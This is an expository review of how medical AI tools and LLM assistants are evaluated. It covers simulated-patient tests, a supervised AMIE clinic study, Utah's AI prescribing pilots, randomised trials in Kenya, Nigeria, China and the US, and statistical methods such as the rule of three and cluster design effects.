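The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely to see where the information went missing. In 16, the person's first message left out facts that the model needed, and only seven of those people mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

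The models also made mistakes. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to get emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. A model would also need to explain which possibility mattered most and why, since asking better questions would not necessarily fix this problem.

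Developers would like to find such problems without recruiting a thousand people, so Bean and colleagues tried replacing the participants with GPT-4o, prompted to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They also did well on different scenarios than people did, so developers could not have used the simulation to predict where people would struggle. Performance on exam questions did not predict this either. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on MedQA questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave a correct answer.

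## First use with real patients under supervision

Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real ones, so a developer eventually has to try the tool in a clinic. The usual first step is a small study in which someone watches for harm and can intervene.

Researchers use a study like this to find faults in the workflow, such as a summary that reaches the doctor after the appointment, and to catch harms common enough to appear among a hundred or so patients. The study is too small to show that patients do better. It does help researchers judge whether a larger trial is practical, because they can record how many people agree to take part, how many finish and how much staff time the supervision takes.

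### What researchers should report

Vasey and colleagues wrote a reporting guideline for these studies, DECIDE-AI, with the help of 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups, according to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. The checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Among other things, researchers should report:

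- which disease, patients and users the tool is for, and where it fits into current care
- which version of the AI they used, and any changes they made to it during the study
- errors, malfunctions and harm to patients
- how people worked with the tool, including when they departed from its advice.

*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review of cancer treatment, argues against settling a model's accuracy before studying its users, as some developers prefer to do. The experiments with doctors and GPT-4 support this view, since an accurate model often did little to help the people using it. DECIDE-AI covers only what to report and sets no pass mark, so a study can follow it fully and still be weak evidence.

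### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE, Google's history-taking chatbot, from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study. The researchers paused recruitment after the first ten patients to read the transcripts and check that the supervision was working. They saw no need to change the protocol.

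Patients could take part if they had a single complaint and clinic staff had already decided it was not an emergency. The researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone whose main language was not English. Patients also needed a laptop or desktop computer, because the supervisor watched their screen over a video call.

The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. Of the 140 patients who agreed by phone to take part, 114 started a chat and 100 finished. Most of the other 14 had technical trouble, but two turned out during the chat to want to discuss a complaint that the study excluded, rather than the reason on their chart. A clinic that screened patients for a chatbot by the stated reason for their visit would also miss some patients like these.

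Seven physicians took turns supervising, with their cameras and microphones off. They had to stop a chat if they saw an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or others, if the chat caused serious distress, if they thought it could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

No chat met any of the four conditions. Supervisors did add something three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. None of these patients came to harm, but a patient chatting alone at home would have had nobody to ask the extra questions.

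The study exposed practical problems. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records, so staff had to email each transcript to the doctor. In 16 of the 60 questionnaires they returned, doctors said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. If that happened as often in a randomised trial, the tool would look less useful than it is. AMIE also became so slow after 50 patients that the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of performance, but the overall results combine data from both models.

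Recruitment was also slow, and the researchers raised the payment to patients from $25 to $50 halfway through. A trial with thousands of patients would need more clinics and a cheaper form of supervision than one physician for every chat.

### What no safety stops in 100 patients can rule out

Suppose that a share *p* of all such chats would require a stop. If one chat has no bearing on the next, the chance of seeing no stops in *n* chats is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5%:

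(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

None of the 100 chats required a stop, but the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of patients. If the rate were higher than about 3%, the researchers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no stops. At this clinic, 3% of the 1,452 urgent visits would be about 44 patients. A rarer harm would be even easier to miss. If a chatbot seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, a study of 100 patients would have about a 90% chance of including no such case.

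A similar calculation for the three occasions when a supervisor added something gives an upper limit of nearly 8%. That is arguably the more useful figure for a clinic thinking of using AMIE without a supervisor.

The rule also assumes that supervisors notice every event and that later patients resemble the ones in the study. The second assumption is doubtful here. More than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60, but the participants were mostly younger. Participants also knew a doctor was watching, which may have made them less likely to test AMIE with odd claims from the internet. Nobody in the study needed emergency care, so the study gives no upper bound on how often AMIE would mishandle an emergency.

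### AMIE's diagnoses and plans

Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. They assessed 98 patients, because two never went to their appointment. The final diagnosis, or something very close to it, was on AMIE's list for 88 patients (90%), among the first three suggestions for 73 and at the top for 55. With so few patients, the true rate for the whole list could be from about 84% to 96%.

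No test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. Many urgent complaints clear up by themselves, so the chart often contained only a clinician's best judgement, and the clinician may have read AMIE's list first. If the list led a clinician to a wrong diagnosis, the study could have counted AMIE as right. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher among these 52 patients than among the 46 with a confirming test, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy was still high in the tested group, so this circularity can't explain most of the result.

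The researchers also compared AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses and treatment plans with the doctors' own. Three physicians rated each case without being told which were AMIE's. There was no significant difference in the quality of the lists, or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but the doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE proposed broader investigations because it had less information, as it could not examine the patient or see the medical record.

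The doctors could do both, and most of those who returned a questionnaire had also read AMIE's transcript. The study therefore compared AMIE with doctors who often had its help, and unaided doctors might have scored lower. The lack of a significant difference also does not mean that the two were equally good, because the researchers tested for differences, not for non-inferiority, and 98 patients are too few to exclude a moderate gap. They also cut the longer list in each pair to the length of the shorter one, to hide which was AMIE's. AMIE's was usually longer, so the raters never saw much of the list that produced the 90% figure.

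Doctors reported in 44 questionnaires that they had read AMIE's output. They called it helpful in 75% of these and said in 57% that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. One doctor called it somewhat harmful. The study had no control group of patients who went straight to the appointment, so nobody can tell whether the changes were improvements, or whether AMIE made visits shorter or diagnoses better.

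Patients generally liked AMIE but rated it lower than actors had in the earlier simulations. Fewer than half of the patients thought it would keep their information confidential. Only a study with real patients was likely to find this problem, because actors don't have their own medical information at stake.

### Utah's pilots

Having a doctor watch every chat is too expensive for routine care. One alternative is to start with full supervision and loosen it as the AI handles more cases. Utah is trying this with AI systems that prescribe. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can give a company temporary relief from some state rules, though federal rules still apply. Its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla Health states that the relief is not an endorsement.

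Nolla's pilot runs until October 2027 and covers adults with acne that isn't severe. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The system can choose only from pre-approved treatment plans that use creams and other topical treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It is still partly a diagnostic tool, because it has to recognise acne and judge how severe it is.

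Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology reports a weekly check, while ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports a check of 10% of each month's prescriptions, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state.

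An earlier pilot, which began in January 2026, lets a system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for 192 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to check renewals for the first 250 patients in advance and for the next 1,000 afterwards, then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Nolla's conditions improve on this agreement, which lists what the company must measure, including agreement with physicians, but sets no pass marks.

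The rule of three gives the highest rate of serious harm that would be compatible with a clean record at each point:

| Point in the pilot | Patients so far | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla: end of approval in advance | 100 | 3% |
| Nolla: end of full review afterwards | 500 | 0.6% |
| Doctronic: end of approval in advance | 250 | 1.2% |
| Doctronic: end of full review afterwards | 1,250 | 0.24% |

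These limits make the AI look safer than the evidence shows, because physicians can block a dangerous prescription in the first stage. A clean record in that stage reflects the physicians' checks as well as the AI's prescribing. Only 400 of Nolla's first 500 patients will have received a prescription that no physician had checked, and a clean record among those 400 gives a limit of 0.75%.

The rate at which physicians disagree with the AI is the more informative result from the first stage. If they disagree with 5 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be about 10%. The observed rate may also be too low because physicians review prescriptions the AI has already written, and automation bias could lead them to approve some they would otherwise reject.

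The last stage is the weakest at catching rare mistakes. Suppose Nolla treats 1,000 patients in a month and makes a serious mistake with five of them. A random 10% sample would miss all five 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Reviewing every side effect helps, but not when the system mistakes a slowly worsening skin disease for acne. The choice of drugs probably protects Nolla's patients most, since a badly chosen acne cream rarely does lasting damage. The same thresholds would be much too loose for a blood thinner, and Doctronic's list includes two common ones, apixaban and rivaroxaban.

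### Results from the renewal pilot

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises Doctronic's first five months of data, released in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They considered 69% of the clinical referrals appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

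Doctronic also has a higher figure, 97%, for renewals that either of two physicians found appropriate. But the second physician looked only at cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second opinion could only raise the score. A fair check would also send a sample of the approved renewals to a second physician, to see how many look doubtful. Doctronic's sample was small and the reviewers were its own physicians, though the state has since started an independent review.

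Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. That may be reasonable if nearly a third of referrals were unnecessary. But the tuned system would be somewhat different, so agreement rates measured before the change would be weaker evidence about it.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had left most of those measurements for later stages. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage, so physicians were approving every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports that the next stage will check 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a review of all of them. If physicians checked only 10%, they would review about 100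 of the next 1,000 patients, and finding no problems would bring the limit back up to 3%.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the pilot only after the state signed the agreement, and it asked for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the system before launch. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

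The American College of Physicians pointed out that a refill request is sometimes a doctor's chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. If the AI renews the drug correctly and nobody notices the decline, the pilot's safety reports are unlikely to pick it up, because there may be no incident to report. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to follow these patients for months and compare them with similar patients whose doctors handled the renewal.

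## Randomised trials of language-model assistants in working clinics

Researchers have run few randomised trials of LLM assistants with real patients. Unlike those trials, the Boston study of AMIE and the Utah pilots had no control group.

In 2025, researchers ran two studies of nearly the same version of AI Consult, an assistant that the clinic chain Penda Health built in Nairobi. In the first, physicians reviewed clinicians' notes and found fewer errors when the clinicians had the assistant. In the second, researchers followed the patients and could not show that the assistant improved their outcomes.

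### How AI Consult works

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and an internship, rather than a doctor. Penda's first LLM assistant waited for the clinician to press a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. The later version starts by itself. When a clinician finishes typing in part of the electronic record, such as the history or the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of local guidelines. The clinician then sees one of three colours:

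- Green means the model has no concerns.
- Yellow means it has moderate concerns, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger. The warning pops up, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before going on.

The clinician still makes every decision. If the clinician changes the plan after a red alert, the model checks it again.

### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced the tool between January and April 2025, randomly giving it to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The software ran silently for the others. The study covered 39,849 visits. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

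OpenAI selected 108 physicians, who rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it (roughly 29% of visits against 35%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (roughly 49% against 57%).

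The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, kappa was only 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment. Random disagreement tends to hide differences between groups rather than create them, so it doesn't explain the improvement. But it makes the error rates themselves doubtful, because a more lenient panel might have found far fewer errors in both groups.

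Unresolved red alerts became less common with the tool only after Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians and told each one how they compared with their colleagues. Before these changes, clinicians left 35% to 40% of visits with an unresolved red alert, whether or not they could see the alerts. Afterwards, the share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. In the first month, before most of the coaching, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, and the difference was not statistically significant. A clinic that installs the software without the coaching may benefit much less. Some of the later improvement may also have come from the coaching itself.

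Penda also phoned patients after eight days. Of those treated by clinicians with AI Consult, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had answers for fewer than 40% of visits.

### Assigning clinicians instead of patients

In the second study, Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as having failed if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Two family physicians then judged each reported event independently, and a third settled any remaining disagreement.

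The researchers randomly assigned clinicians, rather than patients, to work with or without AI Consult. This was a cluster-randomised trial, in which each clinician's patients formed one cluster. If the researchers had randomised patients, the same clinician would have seen alerts for some patients and not for others. Anything the clinician learned from the alerts would also have helped patients in the control group, making the tool look less useful than it was.

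Korom and colleagues found signs of this kind of learning. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the model's first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians without it.

Researchers can also randomise periods of time. *Taking a closer look* describes a trial of a diagnostic app at two urgent care practices, in which the weeks when the app was used were chosen at random. All patients who came to a practice in the same week were in the same group. But what a doctor learns during a week with the app will carry over to the next week, even if the app is not in use then.

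Some contamination probably remained in the Kenyan trial. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same clinics and could swap advice, and a software fault briefly gave some of the control group access to AI Consult. The timing may have mattered more, because the trial began four days after the first study ended, in the same chain of clinics and with about the same number of clinicians. If the researchers assigned them afresh, about half the control group had just spent up to 11 weeks using the tool. Anything those clinicians had learned from it would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

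### Opposite results before and after adjustment

| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

On these raw figures, patients did very slightly worse with the tool. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of patients without one, and the odds ratio compares the two groups:

Crude odds ratio = (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) ≈ 1.08

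After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool. Neither result is statistically significant but, oddly, they point in opposite directions.

The paper doesn't explain the reversal. The most likely reason is that the two groups drew their patients from the clinics in different proportions. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. Such imbalances arise easily when researchers randomise about 100 clinicians and some see many more patients than others. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman tend to do worse whoever treats them, the group with the tool started at a disadvantage.

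An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate in both clinics but appears to raise it overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A few busy clinicians with unusually sick patients could have the same effect.

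The adjusted result is the better guide because it accounts for where patients were treated and by whom. It was also the trial's main analysis, chosen before the researchers saw the data. It is still imprecise, since the statistical model had to separate the effects of the tool, 16 clinics and 103 clinicians using only 196 failures.

The adjusted estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model estimated each clinic's result partly from the results of the others, which pulled all the estimates towards the average.

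### How many patients a trial needs

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. A halving is a lot to expect from software that only gives advice. A smaller fall, from 2.0% to 1.5%, would spare one patient in 200 a treatment failure and would still be worthwhile at AI Consult's running cost of about $0.04 per patient.

If every patient's result were independent of the others, the number needed in each group would be:

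*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 10,800

But patients of the same clinician are not independent. A careful clinician's patients will all tend to do a little better, so 91 patients of one clinician provide less information than 91 patients of 91 clinicians. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. The sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect, where *m* is the number of patients per clinician:

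Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

The trial analysed about 91 patients per clinician. With an assumed ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, so each group would need about 20,500 patients. That would take about 225 clinicians per group, but Penda has little more than 100 in total.

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group if independent | Patients per group with an ICC of 0.01 |
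|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.75% | 46,200 | 87,800 |

With nearly 4,700 patients per group, the trial was large enough only for the first row.

These numbers are sensitive to the ICC, which researchers have to guess in advance. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5, equivalent to an ICC of about 0.006. Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026) observed an ICC of 0.018, though for a different outcome, in an American trial of sepsis care reported in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*. An ICC that high in Kenya would raise the requirement in the second row to about 28,300 patients per group.

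The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08. If treatment fails for 20 of every 1,000 patients without the tool, that range means about 11 to 22 failures with it. The trial is good evidence that AI Consult did not halve treatment failure in these clinics or increase it much. It can't exclude a fall of about a quarter, which is close to the best estimate, or no effect.

The trial also cannot exclude rare harms. The paper's abstract describes the assistance as safe, but its discussion includes the caveat that the trial set no non-inferiority margin for safety. Fourteen patients in the AI Consult group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalised, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. By the rule of three, finding no harmful events among 4,693 patients is still compatible with a rate as high as about 6 in 10,000, and reviewers could easily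 overlook harm from a missed diagnosis.

Deaths and hospital stays would be more meaningful outcomes than treatment failure, but they were too rare. Simulations after the first results suggested that detecting a modest difference in them would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

### Where the benefit was lost

The notes improved in the second study, as they had in the first. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating with AI Consult were 1.74 times as great for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as great for the treatment plan.

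Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts, and their ratings suggest one reason why the model improved the notes more than it helped patients. They rated 91.8% of the model's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only a fifth of cases, followed part of it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified 71.6% of the time. Much of the advice's value was probably lost because clinicians didn't follow it fully. It is hard to say how much, because those who followed part of the advice may have followed the part that mattered most.

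Pressing clinicians to follow the advice would also carry risks, since 4.2% of it was unsafe or inappropriate. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a safety study at 16 Kenyan clinics in which an LLM gave harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians adopted at least part of it in 59% of those visits, although follow-up found that no patient came to harm. In the trial, where most red alerts were sound, clinicians adopted at least part of the advice in 77% of them. The two studies measured different things, but the comparison suggests clinicians were only moderately good at telling bad advice from good.

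The other reason is that most errors in the notes don't lead to treatment failure. The physicians in the first study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. About 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up whatever the clinician prescribes. Prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic is an error, for example, but patients rarely return within two weeks because of it.

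If every treatment failure resulted from an error, and AI Consult prevented 13% of them, the same proportion as in the first study, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%. A trial would need tens of thousands of patients per group to detect that difference, as the last row of the sample-size table shows. The tool could therefore have prevented as many errors as Korom and colleagues found without producing a visible change in the trial.

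Some benefits, such as better control of blood pressure, would also take years to appear, but the trial gives little evidence that they will. Clinicians with AI Consult newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults checked, compared with 5.5% in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The tool also did not measurably improve the use of antibiotics for fever. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the cost of running the model, but the researchers decided on that analysis only after the trial, and the model's cost doesn't include coaching or upkeep.

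### A Nigerian study with several judges

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used a different design, which let them compare judgements of the same care. They worked at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 21 community health workers and 660 patients. Each visit went as follows:

1. A health worker questioned and examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
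2. An LLM commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a revised version.
3. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient independently, and treated them.
4. Staff offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, even if the physician had not ordered them.
5. The physician compared the health worker's two plans, without being told which one came after the LLM's advice.

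Every patient had both plans, so the researchers did not need a separate control group, and differences between patients could not distort the comparison. Neither plan was given to patients, so the study can show whether the advice made the plans better, but not whether anyone recovered faster. For the first few weeks, a software error always showed physicians the original plan first, so the researchers used only the 491 later patients for the physicians' ratings.

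After getting the LLM's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. They said after 95% of visits that the LLM had helped them give better care.

The clinic's physicians saw little difference between the original and revised plans. They found at least one error in 64.2% of the original plans, and the advice lowered that share by 0.9 percentage points. The advice slightly reduced the number of plans missing a drug or instructions, but increased the number of useless tests. The share of plans with a risk of very serious harm fell by about one percentage point, though this could have been due to chance. The physicians correctly guessed which plan was revised somewhat more often than chance would predict, but adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

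The laboratory results were mixed. The advice led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. For the positive one, the LLM's advice was to confirm the result before treating the patient, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. The advice also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, which found one patient with each condition. The yield for anaemia was poor, since about 11% of patients screened in the study had it. With only 27 tests, though, this may have been chance.

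Finally, three academic physicians from Kano reviewed the records of 59 patients, with two reviewers for each patient. They saw both of the health worker's plans, the clinic physician's notes and the test results, but never met the patients.

| Who or what judged the plans | Share with an error before the advice | Change after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic physicians, all patients in the blinded comparison | 64.2% | −0.9 points |
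| Laboratory tests (wrong treatment for the three conditions) | 7.4% | −0.4 points |
| Clinic physicians, the 59 selected patients | 93.2% | −3.6 points |
| Academic reviewers, the same 59 patients | 63.4% | −15.8 points |

Only the last change is statistically significant. The researchers picked these 59 patients because the clinic physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or saw a large difference between the two plans, so the 15.8-point fall doesn't apply to patients in general. The important result is that two sets of physicians reached different conclusions about the same plans, although the size of that disagreement is also uncertain with only 59 patients.

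The researchers also used GPT-5 to compare each suggestion with the clinic physician's plan. The LLM assistant suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plans closer, which is only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

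The clinic physician's plan is an imperfect standard. The physicians failed to order tests for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia or a urinary tract infection, so some advice that moved a plan away from theirs may have been right.

### Why notes can mislead reviewers

A reviewer can judge only what the clinician wrote down. Suppose a patient with tuberculosis has a cough and has been losing weight, but the clinician never asks about weight loss. The note describes an ordinary cough, and a diagnosis of bronchitis fits it. An LLM that reads the note doesn't know about the weight loss either. Its advice can make the diagnosis, tests and treatment more consistent with each other, and the reviewer will probably give the revised note a higher score, but the tuberculosis is still undiagnosed.

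Notes can also improve when care does not. A clinician may always tell patients to come back if a fever lasts but seldom record that advice. If an alert prompts the clinician to write it down, the reviewer will count one fewer error, even though the patient heard the same advice. In the first Kenyan study, history-taking errors fell the most, by 32%, but history-taking is also where it is hardest to tell whether a clinician failed to ask a question or just failed to record the answer.

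Using an LLM as the reviewer may add to the problem. When GPT-4.1 rated the Kenyan notes, it found 21.5% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, whereas the physicians found 12.7% fewer. GPT-4.1 may have detected real improvements that the physicians missed, or it may just rate the kind of plan recommended by GPT-4o, which gave the advice, more favourably.

Missing facts explain less of the disagreement in Nigeria, because the academic reviewers could read the clinic physician's notes. Abaluck and colleagues also tested this explanation by giving the LLM the physician's description of each patient in place of the health worker's and generating the advice again. Its test suggestions moved somewhat closer to the physician's choices, but its drug suggestions did not change significantly.

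The academic reviewers and the clinic physicians seem to have disagreed mostly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM prompted health workers to address it, and the academics gave the workers more credit for this than the clinic physicians did. The clinic physicians had met the patients, and may have doubted that someone who came in with a different complaint would keep taking the tablets. But the academics had more training and may have better understood the long-term danger. Researchers would have to follow such patients to see whether they took the tablets and whether their blood pressure fell.

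Ratings of notes can show whether a tool affects what clinicians record, but they are a surrogate outcome. In these two countries, the improvement shrank or disappeared when researchers used a measure closer to the patient.

### Positive trials in Chinese and American hospitals

Trials that measure surrogate outcomes need fewer patients. Changes in these outcomes can also be easier to attribute to an LLM than changes in outcomes such as death, which many other things affect, according to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026). The trials with clearly positive results have mostly measured outcomes that are easy to attribute.

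*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the chatbot PreA at two large hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without first seeing a general doctor. PreA, which runs on a small OpenAI model, takes the patient's history and writes a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Because the patient uses the chatbot, the researchers could randomise patients individually. They analysed 2,069 patients of 111 specialists. A third used PreA alone, a third used it with help from staff, and a third did not use it.

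| | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Average consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Specialists' rating of how well the report helped to coordinate care (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patients' rating of how easy communication was (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and patients who had help from staff did about as well as those who used PreA alone. Specialists spent an extra 0.18 minutes reading each PreA report before the consultation, so they saved about 1.1 minutes per patient overall, or roughly a quarter of their time. The process took longer for patients, who first spent an average of 3.5 minutes with the chatbot.

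The ratings are weaker evidence than the times. Basu (2026) points out in a commentary on the trial, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, that patients knew whether they had used PreA and specialists could easily tell. In the control group, the specialist's report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any real report would seem more helpful. A fairer test of the LLM would have been to compare it with a short paper questionnaire, with the control patients' answers passed to the specialist.

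The trial did not measure whether the diagnoses were right or whether patients recovered. Tao and colleagues found that a computer program could not reliably tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used PreA. They take this as reassurance that specialists were not simply copying the chatbot. But it also suggests that PreA did not change the specialists' decisions much, even though many specialists said its diagnostic suggestions were useful. There is therefore good evidence that PreA saves specialists' time, but not yet that it helps them diagnose. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion trial by an overlapping team.

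The American trial by Boussina and colleagues tested feedback after treatment instead of advice during it. At two emergency departments in San Diego, an LLM checked the records of patients with sepsis when they left hospital to see whether their care had met a national quality standard. Three experts reviewed each assessment and agreed with 92%. Half of the 66 physicians then received an email about each of their cases, with reasons if the care had fallen short, and occasionally a phone call from the head of the sepsis programme. The other half received the usual feedback, which covered a small sample of cases and arrived three or four months later.

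Care met the standard for 82.9% of the 180 patients in the feedback group and 70.1% of the 121 in the control group. The adjusted difference was 13.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4). This shows that rapid feedback can change what physicians do or record, although the feedback also involved experts and phone calls.

Most of the gain came from one requirement, to give a large volume of fluid or record a good reason for giving less. This requirement was not met for 1.7% of patients in the feedback group, compared with 13.2% in the control group. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that physicians may have become better at recording their reasons without treating patients differently. Deaths within 30 days and admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly, but a trial of 301 patients could have detected only a very large effect on either. A larger trial might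 not find an effect, because a recent review that they cite found no moderate- or high-quality evidence that meeting the standard improves survival.

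## Randomised trials of AI in screening and imaging

Trials of AI that reads scans and heart recordings have been much larger than trials of LLMs. A few followed patients long enough to measure more than what doctors found or wrote down. The most complete example is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish breast screening trial.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Sweden invites most eligible women to screening every 18 months to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Many other countries also use two readers, although their screening programmes are short of radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

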